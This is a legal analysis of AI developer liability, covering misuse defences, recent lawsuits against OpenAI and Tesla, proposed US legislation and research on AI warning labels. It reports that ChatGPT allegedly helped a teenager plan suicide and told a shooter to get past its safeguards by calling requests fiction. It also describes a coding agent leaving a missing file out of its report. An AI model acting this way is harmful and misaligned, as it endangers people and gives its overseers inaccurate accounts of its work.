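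The German law firm Grünecker is more critical of the Munich court in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It doubts that summarising information in natural language should automatically make the summary the provider's own statement, and warns that providers may respond by suppressing too much. That could happen, since a company that fears liability for every unflattering summary might refuse to answer questions about fraud, even when accurate answers would protect consumers. The firm thinks the judges' remarks on complaints may be more important. The judges suggested that once a person objects, the provider should compare the output with its sources, even if the error isn't obvious. Such a duty would have helped the publishers in February without requiring Google to check every answer in advance.

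### Victims who never used the model

The publishers could at least search for their own name and complain. People harmed by a large accident or attack usually have no such opportunity. If someone uses a model to help release a nerve agent in a railway station, the passengers have not read a warning or accepted the risk in exchange for a cheaper subscription.

Some of the passengers would have accounts with the developer, because so many people do, and the developer might point to its terms. Disney tried something similar in 2024, after a woman died from an allergic reaction following a meal at a restaurant in its Florida resort. It argued that her husband had to take his claim to arbitration, partly because he had once signed up for a free trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after public criticism, so no judge ruled on it. A court would probably read an AI developer's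 terms as covering the user's own use of the service, not an attack by a stranger, but a carefully drafted clause could make the dispute closer than it should be.

A more serious argument is that everybody accepts some risk by living in a society that benefits from technology, as pedestrians accept the risk from passing cars without signing anything. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), George Fletcher, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that people should bear the risks they impose on one another in roughly equal measure, as drivers do, but may claim compensation when someone exposes them to a much greater risk than they impose in return. A passenger in the railway station imposes no comparable danger on an AI developer. The passenger may benefit from AI, for example through a new medicine, but so may people whom AI never harms.

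A legislature can limit victims' claims without their individual consent, and Congress has done so for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a reactor accident and, in return, provides for a compensation fund. The fund is now about $16 billion, most of which reactor owners would pay in after an accident. The US Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), noting that the law gave victims reasonable assurance of compensation. Illinois's SB 3444 would have taken away victims' negligence claims after a catastrophe without providing a fund.

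The SAFE AI Act would move in the opposite direction. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Its backers are three members of the US House, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, announced an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Nobody has yet introduced it as a bill, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

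A rule like this places liability mainly where it is hardest to argue that the person harmed accepted the risk. It fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's network while doing an innocent task. The network's owner never accepted the risk, and neither the user nor the developer wanted the break-in. The clinic's patient is a harder case because, although the omission was unintended and the patient is a third party, OpenAI could argue that leaving a file out of a report is not an action against anyone.

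The word "unintended" could also exclude the passengers in the railway station, because a person who asks an AI model for help with a nerve agent and gets it has received what they intended. The developer did not intend it, so the result may depend on whose intention the final text refers to. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, avoids the problem by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control.

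The Future of Life Institute would also limit developers' use of contracts to avoid liability. The AI LEAD Act and the European directive protect injured people against waivers. According to the institute's summary, its proposal would ban liability waivers and forced arbitration, and would also void any contract that forces others to indemnify a frontier developer. A second model bill from the institute, on product liability, would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to its customers.

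Such a rule would protect the programmer's company in the clinic example, which might otherwise have to reimburse OpenAI for everything the patient recovered. But it would also prevent some sensible agreements. A hospital group that modifies a model and controls how its staff use it may be better placed than the developer to prevent an accident, and might agree to bear the cost of one in exchange for a lower price. A narrower ban could void these clauses only in standard terms that the customer had no chance to negotiate.

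## Whether a prohibited use is still a foreseeable one

Developers also argue that the user broke their rules, a defence lawyers call misuse. OpenAI forbids people to use ChatGPT for self-harm, and Tesla tells drivers to watch the road while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, is steering. Each company has argued misuse in court after a death. The defence usually fails if the maker should have expected the misuse, and a written ban is often good evidence that the maker did expect it.

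### Tyres, cologne and a safety gate

American courts once gave makers more protection. Under comment h to section 402A of the Second Restatement, a product is not defective if it is safe for normal handling. The comment's example of abnormal handling is knocking a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off. Most courts now consider whether the maker should reasonably have foreseen the use, normal or not. Makers still do not have to guard against "every conceivable mode of use and abuse", in the Third Restatement's words.

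In *LeBouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (1980), a man who had been drinking was driving a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles per hour when the tread came off a tyre. He died, and his passenger was hurt. Tests had shown the tyres to be safe only up to 85. A federal appeals court upheld a judgment against Ford, the car's maker, for failing to warn adequately. Ford had put a powerful engine in a car it marketed to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to drive too fast. Ford's manual recommended high-speed tyres for continuous driving above 90, but an owner could not tell from it whether the car already had them.

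In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), two teenagers in Maryland wanted to scent a candle. One of them poured Fabergé cologne on it just below the flame, and the burst of fire burned 17-year-old Nancy Moran, who was standing nearby. The cologne was mostly alcohol, and the bottle had no warning about fire. Maryland's highest court restored the jury's award even though Fabergé could hardly have predicted this use, because the company only had to foresee that cologne might come close to a flame in somebody's home. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's developer does not have to foresee a particular conversation to be liable, only the kind of danger involved.

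Neither Ford nor Fabergé had banned the use that caused the injury. A ban makes foreseeability easier to prove, because companies seldom prohibit uses they haven't thought of. But some bans are very weak evidence of foreseeability. For years, Apple's licence for its iTunes music software prohibited customers from using the software to develop nuclear weapons. Apple's lawyers had export rules in mind, so the clause doesn't show that the company expected a customer to try.

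A ban is much better evidence that a use was foreseeable when the company also trains its model to handle the forbidden request, builds software to detect it and counts how often it occurs. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. After publishing that estimate, OpenAI could not plausibly call such conversations unforeseeable.

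Some courts have protected makers from liability even for misuse they foresaw. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic-moulding machine crushed the hand of a 17-year-old factory worker. His employer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate to suit its production method, and there was evidence that the maker knew about the practice. The jury put 40 percent of the blame on the maker. New York's highest court threw out the award, holding that a company that sells a safe machine is not liable when the buyer makes it unsafe by substantially changing it.

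A developer could compare that hole to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. The comparison works well for downloading a model and retraining it to remove its safeguards. It is weaker for only typing into a chat box, because the developer built the system to accept whatever people type and still controls how it responds.

### What misuse does to a claim

In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. Kirk Daly died when the door of his Opel opened in a collision and he fell out. He had been drinking, was not wearing a seat belt and had not locked the door, although the owner's manual advised drivers to do both. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a jury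 could reduce the damages for such conduct even under strict liability, but that the conduct did not bar the claim.

In California, a developer that blames the user is making either an argument that would defeat the lawsuit or one that would only reduce the damages. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's complaint includes both.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. Bloomberg Government reports that his parents originally alleged that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January 2025, was helping him plan his death by April, and mentioned suicide 1,275 times in all. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes a statement in which the family's lawyer also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered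 to write a suicide note. No judge or jury has decided whether these allegations are true.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted the same day, adds that the complaint quoted only selected parts of his conversations.

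The answer also relies on four provisions of OpenAI's terms and policies.

| What OpenAI cites | Was a breach foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| Nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. | Yes. OpenAI trained its models to respond to people in crisis and ran software to detect messages about self-harm. |
| Nobody may bypass its safeguards. | Yes in general, because users had been trying to do so since ChatGPT's release. |
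| Anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. | Yes. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2024, 26 percent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. |
| Users rely on output at their "sole risk". | The question does not arise. This clause assigns risk and does not prohibit any use. |

OpenAI attributes the harm, to the extent that anything caused it, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Lawyers list every defence that might apply, because a defendant can lose the right to raise one it leaves out of its answer. The argument is therefore less unusual than some press coverage suggests. Futurism, which quotes the passage, calls the argument shocking, and PC Gamer found it unbelievable that OpenAI would base any part of its defence on a breach of its terms.

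The items on OpenAI's list differ greatly in strength. "Unauthorized" only means that OpenAI had not permitted the use, and a company cannot make a use unforeseeable by withholding permission. "Unintended" does not help OpenAI much either, since Fabergé was not protected by the fact that it never intended anyone to pour its cologne on a candle. Under California's rule on misuse, only "unforeseeable" use could defeat a product claim completely, and the evidence that this use was unforeseeable looks poor.

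Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson relies on changes to the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Stocktwits, he says that OpenAI changed it twice to require ChatGPT to discuss self-harm. In the May 2024 version, OpenAI told models to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources, but also said that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation".

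OpenAI had a respectable reason for that instruction, since ending such a conversation abruptly can be dangerous. But if the company decided that ChatGPT should keep talking to people about suicide, it is hard to call those conversations misuse. OpenAI would have to say that misuse begins later, for example when a user hides the purpose of a request. Even that may not work, because The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Adam had presented some requests as research for a story, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea.

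The referrals to help are OpenAI's best evidence that it took care, and a jury might conclude that Adam ignored good advice. But they also suggest that the system had detected the danger more than 100 times, so the family can argue that OpenAI should have designed it to do something else by then.

OpenAI could cite *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co.* (1984), in which a woman who had tried to end her life in a Ford sued over the car's design. A federal court in New Mexico dismissed the claim because Ford did not have to foresee such a use or design against it. Many courts have also treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and a death. The Raines have a good reply to *Daniell*, because the car did not influence the woman's decision, whereas they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's.

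Even comparative fault may be inappropriate if a defendant's job includes preventing self-harm. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court refused to let hospital staff reduce their liability by blaming a suicidal patient for injuring herself, because they had a duty to protect her from doing so. OpenAI would answer that it runs a general-purpose chatbot, not a hospital. That distinction is fair, but it weakens the more a company designs its product to respond to people in crisis. If a California jury did assess Adam's share of the blame, it would compare his conduct with that of a reasonably careful person his age, not that of an adult.

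The Raine case appears to have had no trial, settlement or ruling on the misuse defence as of early December 2026. A ruling on that defence in any of the combined ChatGPT suits in San Francisco would also matter to the Raines.

### The driver who dropped his phone

A jury has considered a similar defence in a case against Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami.

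Tesla had told drivers, in the manual and on the car's screen, to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had taken his eyes off the road while pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. McGee accepted responsibility for his conduct, but he testified that he had "trusted the technology too much" and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

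The claimants argued that Tesla had made this kind of inattention likely. Their evidence on marketing included the name "Autopilot" and public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the company's cars could already drive more safely than a person. On design, they pointed out that Tesla's manual reserved automatic steering for limited-access highways, but its software let McGee switch it on elsewhere. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for. The Model S also checked a driver's attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which does not reveal where the driver is looking.

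The point about roads matters most for AI developers because Tesla could have used a map and the car's location to block the use it prohibited. A developer is in a similar position if its terms forbid something its own software could easily detect and stop.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee, and set the claimants' total compensation at $129 million. Florida law generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla's part was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million.

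McGee's misuse would have had a very different effect under other rules.

| Legal effect of McGee's misuse | Compensation Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| It defeats the claim completely. | Nothing, and therefore no punitive damages either |
| It reduces Tesla's liability to its own share, as in Florida. | $42.57 million |
| It gives Tesla only a right to recover part of the money from McGee. | $129 million |

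Comparative fault can also defeat a user's own claim. If McGee had suffered a $1 million injury and sued, with fault divided in the same percentages, he could have recovered $330,000 under the rule Florida had in 2019 and California still has. Florida changed its law in 2023, and most claimants who are more than half to blame for their own injury now recover nothing. A user who ignored a developer's warning would therefore risk losing much more to comparative fault in Florida than in California.

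Benavides and Angulo were not using the car and had done nothing wrong, so they resemble the patient in the clinic example. McGee resembles the programmer, because both failed to do the checking the maker had asked for.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation, and they want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, a limit they say Florida law requires.

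The result of that second request depends on which figure the court triples. Tripling Tesla's own share gives about $127.7 million, which would cut the total to about $170 million. Tripling the full $129 million gives $387 million, so the $200 million would stand. The court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December. 凤凰网 reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March, though its sponsor could bring it back.

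### The name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles could challenge Tesla's marketing without proving that it had caused a crash. In 2022 the department accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to supervise the car. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the names were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing first.

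Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla nevertheless went to court to overturn the finding.

The name "Autopilot" could affect whether misuse was foreseeable, as well as whether drivers were deceived. A driver who hears it may pay less attention, which Tesla's manual forbids, much as Ford's marketing of a fast car made speeding more likely. Tesla could answer that aircraft autopilots also need a pilot's supervision, and that some drivers know this. But a developer that wants to rely on a prohibition should at least avoid advertising that encourages people to break it.

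### California's law on autonomous AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

California's AB 316 covers people who use AI as well as those who build it, so in the clinic example neither OpenAI nor the programmer could escape liability by arguing that Codex left the missing file out of its report on its own. OpenAI could still blame the programmer for not checking the report, and the programmer could blame OpenAI for the omission, because AB 316 expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

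AB 316 would probably change little in a dispute like *Raine* or *Benavides*, since OpenAI and Tesla both blamed a person. It matters more for AI agents that take many steps without supervision, but a developer could still avoid the word "autonomous" and argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The law permits that argument. It might succeed for a behaviour that no competent test would have revealed, but it would have almost no chance for a failure mode the developer had already published, such as the omissions described in OpenAI's system card.

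### When the user commits a crime

The case for blaming the user is strongest when the user deliberately hurts other people. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured several others. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. PBS reported in May 2026 that Ikner had pleaded not guilty and that Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, had sued OpenAI that month. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another suit in August.

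Joshi alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT about mass shootings and when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT did not flag the conversations or pass them on to anyone. Claims Journal (2026) reports that her claims include defective design and failure to warn the public. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" and had given factual responses to questions.

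In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, Law360 reports. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for violence shows that it expected some users to ask for help with violence, but that does not settle whether it owed a duty to the victims of that violence. A carmaker knows that robbers will use some of its cars to get away, but courts do not make it pay for the robberies. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court dismissed claims against makers of video games, a film and websites after a 14-year-old shot and killed three classmates at a Kentucky school. The court held that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen that their work would lead a boy to murder.

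A chatbot's developer differs from a game maker because its system receives and answers each of the user's messages. The question about the student union is harmless by itself, since a student might ask it to avoid a queue. It is much more worrying after a conversation about mass shootings, and only OpenAI's system had received both the question and that conversation. Joshi's lawyers will have to prove that a reasonable design would have connected the two without also reporting thousands of harmless users, such as novelists and worried parents, to the police.

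If they can, the gunman's crime will not necessarily protect OpenAI. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, another person's crime does not end a defendant's liability if the likelihood of that crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a building's lock broken cannot escape a burgled tenant's claim just because the burglar broke the law.

Florida's rules on dividing fault could then make the case far more expensive for OpenAI. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown attacker shot a customer in a shop's car park, and the customer sued over poor security. The state's supreme court held that the defendants could not reduce their damages by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. A 2023 law changed this for property owners but does not mention product makers. If a jury put a family's loss at $10 million and found OpenAI 5 percent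 at fault, OpenAI would owe $500,000 if fault were divided and possibly the full $10 million if it were not. A deliberate crime makes the claim harder to win than the one against Tesla, but it could leave the developer paying a larger share of the damages.

The widow of one victim has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Judge Conway had left that question open in *Garcia*. A ban on violent use could help OpenAI on this point. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI can cite its ban as evidence that it intended to prevent violence, although the same ban helps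 to prove that it foresaw the danger.

OpenAI is in a weaker position over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people on 10 February 2026. It had banned the shooter's account the previous June, but she opened another and kept using ChatGPT. People had been getting around account bans this way for decades, so OpenAI could hardly call it unforeseeable. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company moved in September to dismiss the American suits because it thinks courts in British Columbia should hear them.

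On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT made public on 8 December. For now, she withheld those about explosives and other weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). *Mother Jones* had reported in September that ChatGPT advised the shooter to bypass its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional. If the records confirm this, OpenAI will find it very difficult to blame her for breaking its rule against doing so.

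## Whether people notice and act on warnings about AI

When a developer argues that a user accepted a risk, broke a rule or should have checked an answer, it assumes that the user noticed and understood its disclosure. Researchers have found that this assumption is often wrong for the notices AI companies use most.

A warning protects people only if they see it, read it, understand it and believe it. They must also remember it at the moment of risk, perhaps months later, and be able to act on it. The losses at these six steps compound. If 80 percent of the people who reach each step get through it, the warning protects only 26 percent of the people it was meant for. At 90 percent a step, it protects 53 percent.

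| Disclosure | Where it usually fails | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Users never see it. | The programmer has no reason to look for it. |
| Terms of service | Users accept them without reading. | The programmer clicks "accept" within seconds. |
| Notice at sign-up | Users forget it. | The programmer signed up months before the clinic's job. |
| Line under the chat box | Users cannot tell which answers are wrong. | The programmer knows that Codex makes mistakes, but not that this report contains one. |
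| Alert about a particular answer | Users stop believing it after too many false alarms. | The programmer dismisses it like the last ten. |
| Any notice shown only to the user | The person at risk may be somebody else. | The nurse and the patient never see it. |

### How many people read the terms

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read more than a small part of it.

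Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a social network the researchers had invented. Their paper, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), reports that 74 percent skipped the privacy policy. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read properly. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent missed this.

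A warning, unlike a contract, has no effect on people who never read it. If OpenAI described Codex's omissions in its terms, and programmers opened terms as rarely as the software shoppers did, the description would reach one or two programmers in every 1,000.

### The line under the chat box

A short notice on the screen is much more likely to be read. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning in a randomised trial of 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Those who also saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for those who did not.

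The trial is weaker evidence against the notice than its title suggests. The students rejected ChatGPT's advice about 85 percent of the time even without a warning, so a warning could do little to make them more careful. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so a student who changed a diagnosis was not necessarily making a mistake.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same ChatGPT notice on readers who were easier to influence. In the first experiment, with 603 American adults, some people read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone. The article shifted readers' views, and adding the notice after it reduced neither their trust in AI nor the article's influence.

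A longer explanation of why AI gets things wrong lowered readers' general trust, but they relied on the article about as much as before. In a second experiment, correcting the article's own claims reduced the article's influence. A developer usually cannot attach such a correction to a chatbot's answer, because if it knew the answer was false, it could change the answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report the most favourable result for a general notice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 people hard logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. When wrong advice conflicted with their own answer, people who saw the reminder refused to follow the advice 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent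 for those who did not see it. People who saw the reminder were no less willing to follow good advice.

The same reminder had no clear benefit when people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, and it did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task. The experiment also gave the reminder a better chance of working than ordinary use would, because participants had already committed to an answer and each saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed reminder would keep working for long.

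Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, compare 18 studies and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods tested. They also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A user can doubt an answer and still rely on it, so a developer that cites a survey in which users say they know AI makes mistakes has shown only that users doubt the answers.

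### What a specific warning adds

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. The conversation moved people's views towards the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when there was no notice, and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified the chatbot as AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also disclosed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would do so, and that it had instructions to hide its aim.

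The plain label failed even though people noticed it. Nearly 98 percent of those shown it remembered it afterwards, but almost everyone in the unlabelled group also knew that they were talking to an AI. The longer notice gave people new information and a reason to resist, but about half of the chatbot's influence remained.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a less encouraging result in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot less than those who didn't, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise or make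 amends. The experiment cannot rule out a small benefit, and it measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

Both warnings were specific, so specificity alone does not explain the different results. A person who knows that a chatbot will argue for a particular policy can discount its arguments for that policy. But someone who knows that a chatbot flatters people still has to work out whether they are wrong this time, while the chatbot tells them they are right. This is a serious problem for any developer that wants to rely on a sycophancy warning after its chatbot has encouraged somebody's delusions.

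For factual errors, the most useful warning may be one that describes where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) reports a similar benefit from warnings tailored to the output. When the AI's answers contained many hallucinations, people who saw tailored warnings answered 81 percent of questions correctly, compared with 56 percent for people who saw no warning. A notice that Codex sometimes fails to report missing files would be closer to these warnings than to the usual statement that AI can make mistakes.

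Even a system that comments on each answer can make little difference to what people do. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 regular chatbot users a browser extension in which a second AI model reviewed every reply for problems such as overconfidence and possible hallucination. The extension recorded its findings without showing them in the first week, then displayed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said it had made them more aware of possible harms.

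Their conversations changed much less. Users challenged the chatbot, asked for a source or checked a claim with it after 8.7 percent of flagged replies when the flags were hidden and 10.8 percent when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures exclude checking outside the chat, but participants did not report more of that in the second week either. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and that added trust is dangerous if the reviewing model misses an error. The extension also flagged about 44 percent of all replies, so a more selective one might have worked better.

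### Doubt, sources and friction

Some developers have the model express doubt in its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from an AI search tool. When the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with the tool less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This kind of warning appears at the right moment, but it works only if the model expresses doubt when it is wrong, and many hallucinations sound confident.

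Bo and colleagues marked the uncertain words in GPT-4o's advice in red and pink. On the logic questions, people rejected wrong advice 62 percent of the time instead of 44 percent. They also followed good advice less often, 52 percent of the time instead of 66 percent, although that drop could have been due to chance. A warning that makes people reject both good and bad advice more often may prevent some injuries, but it also makes the tool less useful.

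Links to sources seem more promising because they make answers easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

But a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with AI help. When the AI's advice came with a supporting citation, they were far more likely to adopt correct advice they had initially disagreed with, but they rejected wrong advice only 35 percent of the time instead of 92 percent. The errors that came with good-looking sources may have been harder to spot anyway, so the citations may not explain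 the whole drop. The result still makes it harder for a developer to blame a doctor for not checking, because these doctors had considered whether the sources supported the answer.

Outside medicine, too, people who check information can still get the wrong answer. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people completed 88 searches using web search, a chatbot or both. Trying to verify what they found had almost no correlation (0.03) with reaching the right answer. The sample is small, but the result gives courts a reason not to assume that a user who was told to check would have found the error.

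Another method is friction, which means making people slow down or think before they can accept an answer. Bo and colleagues tested this by removing the final answer from the advice, so that people had to work it out. On the logic questions, people refused wrong advice 63 percent of the time. In one measure of the jar task, however, the share who used good advice at all fell from 91 to 67 percent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three kinds of friction reduced the bias caused by AI recommendations. A developer that adds a confirmation button therefore needs to test whether it helps with the specific task people are using the AI for.

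### The medical disclaimers that disappeared

AI models released in 2025 gave fewer medical warnings than earlier models did. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted the answers in which the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models. For questions about mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, it fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025.

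Some of the decline depends on what the researchers counted. They excluded advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a statement that the model is not a doctor. They also accessed the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they did not count notices that an app displays around the conversation. Their figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people use medical advice from chatbots, cites other research in which 70 to 100 percent of chatbot answers still contained disclaimers about health advice. No comparable count appears to cover models from 2026.

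The older disclaimers were not well placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 percent of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a confident mistake can quickly hurt someone. Models that diagnosed medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. That could be reasonable if the remaining errors were rare and mild, but the researchers did not measure the harm from those errors.

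Losing these disclaimers may not have made patients much less safe. *But it sounded confident* found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's stated willingness to get a second opinion. The loss could matter more in court. If a developer's older model told people it was not a doctor and its newer model does not, the developer will find it harder to argue that it warned people when they needed it. The claimant's lawyer will also ask who decided to remove the disclaimer.

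### Howard Latin's argument

Legal scholars had doubts about warnings long before chatbots. Howard Latin set out these doubts most fully in *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994). He thought that most accidents happen to people who are tired, hurried or distracted, and who never make a choice about the danger. The drafters of the Third Restatement cited Latin when they argued against using warnings in place of a safer design.

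He argued mainly that better wording cannot solve this. A household contains far more warnings than anyone can remember. People pay less attention to products they have used safely before, underestimate their own chance of an accident, and forget instructions they understood when they read them. Each additional warning also reduces the attention people give the others.

Latin's argument fits AI well, because people learn not to check a tool that is usually right. Suppose Codex leaves something out of one report in 100 and ends every report with a reminder to look for missing steps. A programmer who follows the reminder will find nothing missing 99 times out of 100. Most people would eventually stop looking, and it would be odd to call all of them careless.

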